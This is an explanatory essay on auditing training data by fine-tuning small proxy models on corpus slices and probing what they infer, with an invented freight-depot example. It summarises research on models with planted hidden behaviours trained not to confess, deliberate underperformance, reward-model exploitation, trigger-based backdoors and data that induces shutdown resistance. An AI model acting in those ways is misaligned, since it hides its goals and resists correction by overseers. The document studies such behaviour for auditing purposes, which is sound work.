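# Auditing training data by fine-tuning small models on parts of it and testing what they infer

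## Facts that a corpus implies but no document states

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a corpus, a collection of up to hundreds of millions of documents or more. What the model can later tell its users depends heavily on the corpus, so developers often check it before training, usually by looking for documents with unwanted content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, and removing them. This can miss information that a set of documents jointly implies but none of them states, which a model trained on the whole set can sometimes infer. Such information is called aggregate content, and the unstated fact or rule behind it, such as which city a code name stands for, is called a latent. One proposal for detecting aggregate content is to train small models on parts of the corpus and question them about what they have inferred.

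During training, a model predicts the next word or word fragment in a document, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Pretraining does this over the whole corpus, and fine-tuning then continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of data. After training, the documents remain only as changes in the weights. Text in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and sits in the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes when it answers. The model can therefore compare two documents in the same prompt line by line, but documents from different moments of training never share a context window, so any connection between them has to form in the weights.

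Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window. The reasoning can be deductive, as when a model must immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born, combining two facts without writing down the year. Facts implied only by the corpus as a whole require inductive reasoning, in which a model infers latent information from evidence spread across many training documents and later uses it with none of those documents in the prompt.

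A filter that reads one document at a time cannot detect a fact that is implied only by several documents together. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies how to keep knowledge about biological threats out of a model. Its pipeline first counts terms from a blocklist in each document. Documents with no more than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, pass without further checks, and a small classifier judges the rest. The pipeline never examines two documents together. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single words or fragments, because unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless pages. That helps when a document states the fact in passing, but not when no document states it. A developer could delete everything that bears on an implied fact, but would first have to know which fact to look for.

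### The Locations task

In the standard demonstration, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could rebuild a deleted fact from the hints that remain. In their formal setup, z is a latent from a set Z of possible values. A function φ_T generates training documents d₁, …, dₙ from z, and another function φ_E generates test questions Q from the same z. The model trains on the documents, then answers the questions with no training document in its prompt. The questions differ in form from the documents, and the model can do well on them only if it has learned z.

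In the Locations task, the latents are the identities of five cities, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each given a code name such as City 50337. Each training document is a short question and answer giving either the distance between a hidden city and a known one or the compass direction from one to the other. Each hidden city is paired with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that no nearby city reveals its identity. The distances were rounded after a random error of up to 200 kilometres was added. Two types of question about 500 cities, in five phrasings each, make 5,000 documents per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities bring the total to 5,045 per city, or 25,225 in all.

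Any one of these documents is nearly useless alone, because a distance of 11,800 kilometres from Santiago fits a ring of places around the globe. A second distance, from another city, narrows the ring to one or two regions. Several hundred more average out the noise and leave Paris as the only large city that fits.

Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, using different code names for cities in each copy. When asked which city a code name stood for, the copies answered correctly 56% of the time on average, excluding refusals. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. Given five dishes, four of them from countries near the right one, the copies put 57% probability on the dish eaten in the hidden city, compared with 20% for random guessing. To check that the models weren't just naming certain cities often, such as Paris, regardless of the code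 name, the researchers measured how often each city's name came up when the question concerned a different code name. The trained models gave the correct city clearly more often than that base rate.

Two features of the design made the task easier than it would be with a real corpus. First, the hidden cities had to be famous, because when the city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 settled on Istanbul, even though the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Second, every training document and test question came with a fixed instruction stating that a GPS company had encoded real cities under ID numbers, so the model did not have to discover that there was something to infer.

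### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks change the kind of latent. In Coins, each document records a single flip of one of four named coins. Two coins are fair and two are biased, with a bias of 0.7 in half the training runs and 0.8 in the other half. A single flip is weak evidence for either bias. A head multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.7 by only 8/7, and even an ideal statistician needs 122 flips to choose correctly nine times in ten. When asked directly to choose between the two, all the models preferred 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. But the models from the 0.8 runs preferred it more strongly, and that difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. An auditor who questioned a single 0.7 model would have got the wrong answer, because finding the bias required comparing models with different training data.

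In the Functions task, 19 simple arithmetic functions have random six-letter names, and each basic document gives one input to a function and its output. Afterwards the model has to write the function's definition in Python. Results varied between functions, and the authors had several guesses about the cause but no firm explanation. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly. It often answered x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it seems to have learned the type of function without the constant. In a separate run the model could define even x + 883, which makes it hard to attribute the successes to stock examples from pretraining.

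The Mixture of Functions task removes the function names. Each run uses two of five functions, and each document shows three input-output pairs from one of the two without identifying it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list, they did better than the baseline but poorly in absolute terms. This task is probably the closest of the five to an ordinary corpus, where hidden regularities are seldom labeled, so the weak result deserves more weight than an average across the tasks would give it.

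Parity Learning has eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. A document gives the sum of four to six of them, drawn with possible repeats, modulo 2: in effect, whether the sum is odd or even. The model has to work back to the single values, a problem that computer scientists use as a standard example of hard learning. GPT-3.5 put 80% probability on the correct values on average, against 50% for guessing. (GPT-4, the larger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the authors gave to both.)

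### The same documents in a prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 could make the same inferences from documents in its prompt. They placed 10, 100 or 200 of the training documents before each test question and did not let the model write out its reasoning. Averaged over the test questions, it did worse on every task than after fine-tuning. On Locations, Coins and Parity Learning it essentially failed, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. They concluded that the fine-tuned model was unlikely to have identified a city by recalling memorised documents at test time, since GPT-3.5 could not do so with 200 relevant documents in its prompt. More likely, fine-tuning had already stored the answer in the weights.

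This comparison of fine-tuning and prompting was uneven, though, and the authors do not present it as a general result. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents while the prompt held 200, and they had chosen the tasks to bring out inference from training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, matched the data more closely. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sets of invented facts, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt, and the model usually did better with the facts in the prompt. The gap was widest for reversals. After fine-tuning on sentences that name a fictional celebrity and then describe them, the model could almost never supply the name from the description, but with the same sentences in its prompt it was nearly always right. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right when the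 fact belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, but prompting still worked better.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Most questions in the later study require the model to reverse or chain together one or two sentences, which a prompt keeps available word for word. Locations requires it to combine hundreds of noisy figures, none of which matters much alone, and the slow adjustment of weights during fine-tuning may in effect average them. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it holds, a fine-tuned model could pick up a faint statistical regularity and still miss a two-step deduction that any careful reader would make.

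### Work since 2024

In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues thought that such inference was too brittle to matter for safety yet, because performance varied widely with the wording of the question and a dangerous case would require much more complex reasoning than their tasks did. They were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026. It is hard to say whether current models do much better, because the four papers that Evans lists for the inductive form date from 2024 and 2025, so none tests a model from 2026.

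In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what training changes by rerunning Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, a model with public weights. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called an adapter, and so needs less compute than full fine-tuning. Often the adapter did little more than add one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. They also trained a vector directly, and adding it only where the code name occurred produced the same kind of inference. Their hypothesis is that the model already represents Tokyo, or the function 3x + 2, along with the information it has about them, and that training only steers the code name towards that representation. If so, a model can infer only latents for which it already has a concept, which is a serious restriction if the model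 is small.

In the same experiments, Gemma showed almost no out-of-context inference on Locations or Functions when it had adapters on all layers, but with an adapter on one well-chosen layer it did well on Functions and had some success on Locations. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger set of adapters overfitted the training documents. Whatever the cause, a model may fail to infer a fact because of how it was trained, so its failure is weak evidence that the documents don't imply the fact.

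Results also depend on how the question is worded. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on relations such as a < b and b < c, then tested a < c. The models mostly beat chance but were inconsistent from one query to the next, and trying several phrasings brought out the correct answer. Their analysis also indicates that the core of the reasoning happens during training, as the 2024 prompt experiment had suggested. The effect was unreliable in a stronger model too. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, then put sample replies in its prompt and asked the model its name. It recognised the chatbot that always answers in German but mostly failed on the other two.

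What a model infers may also be false. For *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. The data gave two facts, such as a city and a language, for a fifth of the people, and only the first fact for the rest. The models inferred the missing fact very well when the link was real (people in Paris speak French). When the link was arbitrary, such as a person's country paired with a programming language, three of the five still ranked the matching language, on average, within one place of the top among all the candidate answers. Four people per pairing were enough to teach the association. The paper attributes this to gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In a simplified one-layer model, gradient descent favours solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), and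 these link the two facts whether or not they are related. An auditor therefore has to look for accidental patterns in a corpus as well as true secrets.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that ordinary training on documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. Questioning a model right after it trains on the documents could miss such a link.

The proposed audit adapts the Locations experiment to search a corpus for facts it only implies. An auditor divides the corpus into slices, fine-tunes a small proxy model on each slice or combination of slices, and asks it questions, or probes, meant to reveal what it has inferred. If the proxy gives an answer that it did not give before fine-tuning and that no document states, the auditor has grounds to suspect that the target model, the large one due to train on the whole corpus, will infer it too.

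## Training a proxy on one slice and testing what it concluded

An audit can start from a suspicion about one slice. Suppose a freight company's delivery records are about to enter a training corpus. The records identify five depots only by number. The company wants to keep the depots' locations secret but has told the developer where they are. The slice contains 2,000 records, 400 per depot, and each gives the distance from a depot to a known city, to the nearest hundred kilometres. Depot 4471, for example, is 3,500 km from both London and Nairobi. It is in Cairo, which no record mentions. The company, its records and all results given for them here are invented, but the steps follow published experiments, especially the Locations task.

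### Choosing and training the proxy

Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning only steers a code name towards a concept the model already has. If so, the proxy must already know something about Cairo. The auditor therefore tries the probes on the model before fine-tuning, with the real name in place of the code. *Connecting the Dots* used a similar check for its food questions. It had GPT-4 list 20 common foods for each country and kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country. The auditor here picks an open chat model with four billion parameters and confirms that it knows koshari is an Egyptian dish.

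The next choice is how to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices, A and B, for each layer it modifies. A layer with frozen weights W then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a 4,096 × 4,096 W, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many.

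An adapter this small may lack the capacity to learn what the slice implies, and the evidence is mixed. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, ran the experiment closest to the depot example. They took map data for 14 small cities, replaced all the names with codes, and trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers about which places lie in or near which others. They then tested the model on the same facts in new wordings. At their best checkpoints, a rank-8 adapter got 79% right and a rank-32 adapter 95%. But the rank-32 adapter also lowered the model's score on unrelated benchmarks by about a quarter, and a rank-64 adapter lowered it by more than 60%. Full fine-tuning did little harm to benchmark scores but got only 76% of the map questions right. It also differed from the adapters in numerical precision and optimisation settings, so rank may not explain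 the whole gap.

An auditor's proxy may never learn the records if its rank is too low. If the rank is too high, the proxy may learn them but then do badly on any probe that calls for general knowledge.

Other results are mixed. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a one-billion-parameter model, LoRA absorbed new knowledge as well as full training once the rank was high enough. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on multi-step procedures. On insurance claims, a judge model scored task success at 2.10 for a rank-128 adapter and 4.47 for full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. None of these studies tests whether a model can infer something its training data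 leave unstated.

The only direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose single-layer adapters succeeded where adapters on all layers failed. But the layer that worked differed by task, from layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 to layers 14 to 16 for Tokyo. An auditor who didn't know the latent would not know which layer to pick, and would have to train several adapters per slice or accept that some runs will miss the latent.

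The auditor then decides how many times to train the proxy on each record. GPT-3.5 made one pass over the documents in Locations and four in Coins, where the data had only 120 distinct rows. Extra passes reduce the error on the training documents but also make it easier for the model to memorise each record separately. A proxy that has memorised "3,500 km" for London can predict that distance without inferring the location that explains it.

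Paraphrasing works against this, because memorising a sentence doesn't help much when the wording changes from copy to copy and the distance stays the same. The researchers generated five phrasings of each question for Locations and fifteen formats for Coins to avoid overfitting to one template. The auditor should produce the variants from fixed templates, because a language model asked to reword the records freely might guess Cairo and write it in. Paraphrasing also makes the proxy's training more favourable than that of the target model, which may see each record once among billions of other documents.

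In the example, the auditor sets aside 200 records to check the fit and writes each of the other 1,800 in five wordings, making 9,000 documents. One pass in batches of 32 takes 282 updates. The proxy then predicts the distances in the unseen records with a typical error of 310 km, close to GPT-3.5's 283 km in Locations for distant cities it had not trained on. The proxy has evidently learned something about where the depots are.

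### Putting the probes

The simplest probe is to ask the proxy which city Depot 4471 is in. For the equivalent question in Locations, the researchers sampled 100 answers and reported the share of valid answers that were correct, excluding refusals. An auditor who does the same should also report the number of refusals, because if the proxy refuses 95 times out of 100 and correctly says Cairo in three of the other five answers, the score is still 60%.

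Multiple-choice questions get around refusals, but the wrong options need care. If the options are Cairo, Lima, Oslo, Seoul and Perth, a proxy could choose correctly just by knowing that the depot is somewhere near the eastern Mediterranean. Using nearby cities as the wrong options tests whether it knows the city. But in the Locations experiments, even an untrained model tended to choose the middle country when given a country and its nearest neighbours. The options for Paris were therefore built around Belgium, whose neighbours include France. The auditor likewise centres the options on Jordan and offers Cairo, Beirut, Damascus, Baghdad and Riyadh. Because models often favour a particular letter, the auditor uses all 120 orders of the five options.

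A downstream question tests whether the proxy can use the latent without being asked to state it. The auditor asks which of five dishes people commonly eat near Depot 4471, and the options are koshari and dishes from the four neighbouring countries. To answer, the proxy has to link the code to the city and the city to its food without being able to write down the intermediate step. Success suggests that the proxy can use the latent as well as name it, which is closer to what a developer would worry about.

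The reversed question gives the latent value and asks for the code, as in "Which of these five depots is in Egypt?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that models trained on facts in one order failed to learn them in the other. In the Functions task, however, GPT-3.5 could often identify the variable name for a given definition. Passing this probe is therefore strong evidence that the model inferred the latent value, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model did not.

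For each multiple-choice probe, the auditor records the probability of every option as well as which one is highest. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, so the auditor can read the probability of each option's letter directly. Accuracy measures only whether the highest-probability option is correct, so it can miss changes in these probabilities. Before training, the depot proxy gives Baghdad 31% and Cairo, the correct answer, 22%. After the first training run, it gives Baghdad 36% and Cairo 34%. Its accuracy on this probe is zero both times, but the probability of Cairo has risen by 12 percentage points.

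In Coins, the researchers could tell the bias from the probabilities for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 fine-tunes and all eight GPT-4 fine-tunes, although every model trained on a bias of 0.7 chose the wrong answer. The probabilities also showed that training had exaggerated the biases. When predicting flips, the models gave the likelier side about 97% for a coin with bias 0.8 and about 82% for one with bias 0.7. A model that called its 0.7 coin a 0.8 coin may therefore have been reporting fairly accurately what it had learned. The researchers rescored the answers against these learned values to check, but the results were inconclusive.

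### Controls and a verdict on one slice

A probability of 34% for Cairo means little on its own, because the proxy may favour Cairo for reasons unrelated to the records. The first control is the untrained model. Its base rate may differ from chance even when the codes are meaningless. Before training, Zheng and colleagues' model preferred the right answer to a matched wrong one in 58% of pairs from the training facts, where guessing would give 50%. An untrained model also tends to refuse direct questions about a depot it has never seen, so any answer after training looks like a discovery. The auditor therefore needs a better control for free-form questions.

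The auditor can get a baseline by shuffling names, as in Locations, asking the trained proxy about the other four depots and measuring how often it answers Cairo. This comparison can be too lenient when the proxy often gives irrelevant answers. In Functions, a model that always gave one of the 19 valid definitions would score 1 in 19 with shuffled names, but one that sometimes gave irrelevant answers would score lower, making the baseline easier to beat.

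For the third control, the auditor trains more proxies on a matched harmless slice that has the same codes, cities and wordings, but distances computed from five other places. This separates the effect of these particular records from the effect of training on records of this kind. An auditor who doesn't know what the slice implies can't build such a close match, but can shuffle the distances among the records instead. This is a weaker control because no location fits the shuffled distances, so the control proxies have nothing to learn.

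Finally, the auditor repeats everything with new random seeds, which change the order of the documents and the adapter's starting values. In Locations, each of the ten GPT-3.5 copies also had its own code names, known cities and phrasings, so that the results didn't depend on a particular code name. The table gives invented results for Depot 4471, averaged over five runs on the real slice and five on the matched slice. Each figure is the probability of the answer that points to Cairo.

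| Probe | Untrained proxy | Shuffled names | Matched slice | Real slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | refuses | 6% | 5% | 19% |
| Multiple choice, close distractors | 22% | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| Downstream question (dish) | 21% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| Reversed question | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |

Before training, the auditor chose the multiple-choice probe as the deciding test. Picking the best of four independent probes afterwards would have raised the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 18.5%. On the chosen probe, the five real runs gave Cairo 34, 41, 29, 38 and 33%, and the five matched runs gave it 23, 26, 21, 25 and 20%. Every real run scored higher than every matched run. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so if the slice made no difference, this complete separation would happen once in 252 times (p = 0.004).

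The slice probably reveals the depot's city, at least to this proxy. The dish probe weakly supports this conclusion. The reversed probe adds no evidence, which is unsurprising because fine-tuned models often fail at reversals.

If all four probes had shown no effect, the auditor could not have cleared the slice from that alone. One remedy is to add records beforehand that imply a known hidden fact, such as 400 records for an imaginary sixth depot in Madrid. If the proxy cannot infer the location of that depot either, the training recipe or the proxy is too weak, and the lack of effect is not evidence that the slice is clean.

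### A thousand slices

A p-value of 0.004 is respectable evidence when the auditor tests a single slice they already suspected. A real audit might run 50 probes on proxies from each of 1,000 slices, for a total of 50,000 tests. At the usual 5% level, the auditor should expect 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500 false alarms even if no slice implies anything. These would cluster by proxy, because the quirks of a proxy's training run affect all the probes run on it.

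The crudest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value must then fall below one in a million, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests under 5%. Comparing five runs with five cannot produce a p-value that low, since the smallest possible is 1 in 252. The same ranking test would need at least twelve runs in each group.

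The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their share of the flagged results. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k. With q set at 10%, no more than a tenth of the flagged results should be false on average, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. With 50,000 tests, a p-value of 1 in 252 is flagged only if at least 1,985 tests have p-values that low. Chance alone would produce about 198 such p-values.

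*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to a different audit, which looks for documents that a model has trained on. It proves control of the false-discovery share under conditional exchangeability, which roughly means that if there is no effect, swapping the tested items with the reference items does not change the statistics. In a slice audit, the matched slice has to be chosen to meet a condition of this kind. A poor match makes the p-values less reliable even before any correction is applied.

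Screening first and retesting later requires less training than running twelve against twelve for every test. Suppose that 210 of the 50,000 tests separate cleanly with five runs a side, most of them by luck. The auditor then trains fresh proxies for those 210 cases only. The Bonferroni threshold is now 0.05/210, or 0.00024, and eight new runs on each side can meet it, because their lowest possible p-value is 1 in 12,870. The original runs must not count towards the second test, since the auditor selected these cases for their extreme results. A real but faint effect may fail the first screen.

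### When the auditor does not know what to ask

The depot auditor knew the answer in advance, but auditors usually won't know what a slice implies, or whether it implies anything. One approach is to list the names and codes that recur in the slice and ask the proxies the same general questions about each, such as what it is, where it is and who runs it. A judge model can then look for answers that proxies trained on the real slice give and those trained on a control slice don't. This would probably catch Depot 4471, but it would miss a latent with no name, like the pair of functions in Mixture of Functions. Every added question also makes the multiple-testing problem worse.

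A second model can also do the questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

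That result is encouraging for slice audits, because a proxy trained on documents may reveal more when it continues a half-written document than when it answers a question. On the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the same tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. But the 40,000 documents for each behaviour described it openly, so the model had read what the agent was looking for. Success was much lower on models that had learned from sample conversations, which only displayed the behaviour and so are closer to aggregate content. When those models also had the stricter of two kinds of training against confession, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools. A proxy in a slice audit has not been trained to hide anything, so the difficulty of auditing it probably lies between these cases.

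Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use the evidence available to them. Agents given the simple version of the text-continuation tool never used it in two thirds of runs. In one case, a tool that reads the model's internal activity turned up the input and output formats of programming problems. This was directly relevant to the model's hidden habit of writing code to pass specific tests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor looking for an unknown latent also has to think of the right hypothesis, which is harder than recognising it.

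AuditBench's success rates also don't measure how often an agent would report a secret in a model that has none, because every AuditBench model has one. This matters for a slice audit, where most slices will presumably be harmless.

A third approach trains the proxy to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained one LoRA adapter across all the copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would describe its behaviour when asked a general question about its habits. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones. The adapter can be attached to any new fine-tune of the same base model, including those with behaviours that were not in its training.

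On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in that comparison. The 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for text continuation would shrink this lead to about one percentage point. When asked repeatedly, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. The adapter is attractive for an audit with thousands of fine-tunes of one small model because the auditor trains it only once and then needs no list of suspected latents.

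The method is weakest on small proxies, however. On new behaviours of the kinds it had trained on, the adapter's accuracy was 77.3% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 37.7% for one with 0.6 billion. False reports are also common, because the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its training even when attached to models that lack them. In a test on two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of its answers reported such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its answers about similar models that did not underperform deliberately. An auditor would have to run the adapter on proxies from matched slices as well and look only at the difference.

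Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model with 52 related habits that all served one hidden aim, scoring well with a flawed reward model. The adapter reported 16 of the habits but never the aim. If the same held for facts, an adapter might report that a proxy had learned a lot about distances from Depot 4471 without mentioning Cairo.

One problem is that the adapter has few examples to learn from, since each one is a whole fine-tuned model. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an adapter trained on 520 such models soon memorised them and stopped improving after about 300 steps. They make new examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models, θ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ, and train the adapter to describe both behaviours together. This works because averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base usually produces a working model that shows something of each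 behaviour. It requires no further fine-tuning of the original models.

On the 14-billion-parameter version of AuditBench, the method raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. The gain was largest, at 7.3 points, for models trained on sample conversations with the stricter training against confession. It was close to zero for models trained on documents with the same stricter training. Boëlle and colleagues also improved how Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough to be a plausible proxy, described ordinary language tasks it had learned. But the adapter's training had included the descriptions of all these test tasks, so this was closer to recognising a known task than to discovering an unknown one.

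Both papers deal with behaviours and tasks. Nobody seems to have trained such an adapter to report facts that a model inferred from scattered documents. An auditor could try this by generating hundreds of data sets like Locations, each with a known latent, fine-tuning the proxy on each one and using the latents as labels. It is unclear whether the adapter would then report kinds of latent missing from its training, and the false reports so far are a reason for caution.

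### Fitting the data without stating the latent

All these methods require the proxy to state the latent in words, but a proxy can learn its training data very well and still be unable to do this, as GPT-3.5 was in Mixture of Functions. In a more extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. The model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the untrained model when tested on whether it could report having a trigger.

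A model can also get better at answering questions about the latents without getting better at predicting held-out training examples. GPT-4 predicted these examples no better than GPT-3.5 on Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, yet it did better on the questions about the latents. So a good fit on held-out records doesn't guarantee that the probes will work, and a larger model may be able to state a pattern that a smaller one has only learned to fit.

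One reason may be that training rewards the proxy only for predicting distances from Depot 4471. To do that, the proxy needs some internal quantity that varies in the right way from city to city, but nothing in the records requires that quantity to connect with the word "Cairo" or with the proxy's existing information about Egypt. If Wang and colleagues' hypothesis holds, the connection forms when the easiest way to fit the data uses a concept the model already has. When another way is as easy, the proxy may fit the data just as well, and the probes will find nothing.

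When the proxy doesn't state what it inferred in answer to direct questions, the auditor can sometimes draw the inference out by asking questions in the format of the training data. For example, the auditor could ask for the distances from Depot 4471 to 50 cities outside the slice and compute the depot's location from the answers. But an auditor who thought of this could do the same calculation on the original records without a proxy. Questions in this format are more useful for checking whether the proxy learned the slice at all. If it predicts held-out records badly, the auditor has learned nothing about the slice. If it predicts them well but fails the probes, it has probably learned a regularity that a better probe or a larger model could reveal, so the auditor should record the result as unresolved and not as a pass.

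### The nearest thing to a full trial

No published study appears to have run the whole audit on aggregate content, from splitting an ordinary corpus into slices to reaching a corrected conclusion about what each slice implies. Researchers have tested the parts separately. The Locations and Coins experiments cover training and probing with a latent the experimenters chose, and AuditBench covers open-ended questioning of models with planted behaviours.

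Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, come closest in scale. They searched for innocent-looking data sets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist being shut down. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each candidate set of about 150 prompts and responses. They then tested the model on a fixed list of prompts, most of which did not mention the behaviour, and a judge model scored the answers. A data set counted only if its score was above the upper end of the 95% interval for the model without fine-tuning. A stronger judge not used in the search then rescored the answers, and at least three of them had to show the behaviour. After these checks and further filtering, 6,575 data sets remained, covering eight behaviours.

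This shows that fine-tuning and questioning a small model can run automatically over thousands of data sets, but not how well the procedure would work as an audit. The comparison with the untrained model cannot separate the effect of a data set's content from the effect of fine-tuning on any data of that kind. The second judge scored stored answers from the same training run, which guards against lenient scoring by the first judge but not against a result that arose by chance in that run. Ye and colleagues also knew which eight behaviours they were looking for and built data sets to produce them, so their count doesn't show how often ordinary slices have such effects or how many a screen would miss. Measuring both for aggregate content would take a corpus with known latents planted in only some slices, and an auditor who did not know which ones.

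## Choosing which slices to train on

The freight company's records arrived as a single file, so the auditor did not have to decide which documents belonged together. In an ordinary corpus, related evidence is rarely in one file. Suppose the 400 distances from Depot 4471 are instead scattered across the company's delivery logs, customs forms from several ports and posts on a drivers' forum, spanning six years, in a corpus of 100 million documents. The auditor has to split this corpus into pieces small enough to train proxies on, and the split determines how many of the distances end up in the same piece.

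### Cutting at random or by source, date, topic or name

Cutting the corpus at random requires no theory of what it implies, and it spreads scattered evidence evenly across the slices. With 20 slices, each gets about 20 of the distances, which would be plenty for a surveyor with a map but might not be enough for a proxy. Random cuts are much more likely to break inferences that depend on particular documents. If one document names the manager of Depot 4471 and another mentions the city where that manager lives, the two land in the same slice only one time in 20. If the inference needs three such documents, the chance is one in 400.

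According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), dividing data by source is the oldest and still the most common practice among developers who adjust the proportions of their training data, though it is too coarse for many purposes. A slice made from one source keeps together whatever an organisation reveals through its own files, such as the delivery logs, but it splits up evidence spread across several sources, so the customs forms and the forum posts would end up in other slices.

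Slicing the data by date works well for traces of a single event. If a company is secretly preparing a merger, the hints in job adverts, court filings and local news probably appear within a few months of each other. A pattern that only shows over years, like the distances from the depot, would be spread across many slices.

Topic slices group documents by subject. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) split a web corpus and a corpus of scientific papers into between 2 and 128 clusters and trained a separate expert model on each cluster. It used balanced k-means, which represents each document as a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of k centres, while keeping the groups about equal in size. *Topic Over Source* (2025) reports that adjusting a corpus by topic consistently produced models with better benchmark scores than adjusting it by source,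 but a partition that improves benchmark scores doesn't necessarily keep evidence together. Topic clusters would probably group the delivery logs with the customs forms, since both are about freight. They would separate these from a forum post praising the koshari near the depot, which belongs with food. In general, they split up evidence that spans several subjects, which is also the hardest evidence for a human reviewer to notice.

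Cutting by named entity means collecting every document that mentions a given name, number or code. For Depot 4471 this is the best cut so far, because it gathers all 400 distances whatever their source, date or topic. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, then tested how well various methods could trace an answer back to the documents the model had learned it from. Most of the more elaborate methods did badly, but BM25, a standard word-overlap formula that gives more weight to rare words, did well throughout because each fact had a name or a set of words that appeared nowhere else.

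Selecting slices by name fails when the documents containing the evidence don't share a name, as in Mixture of Functions. It also misses documents that use another name for the same thing (such as "the Nile warehouse"), unless the auditor knows the alias.

### Cutting by activations or gradients

Documents that share neither words nor subject can still have similar effects on a model. An auditor can look for such documents by comparing their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads them, or their gradients. A document's gradient is the list of small weight changes that training on it would make, so training on two documents with similar gradients changes the model in similar ways.

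Grouping documents by activations mostly puts together those that the model already represents as being about the same thing, but fine-tuning the proxy on such a group may not teach it that thing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. They identified internal features that cause the behaviour and ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated those features. The top documents clearly shared a theme of villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably make a model harmful, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

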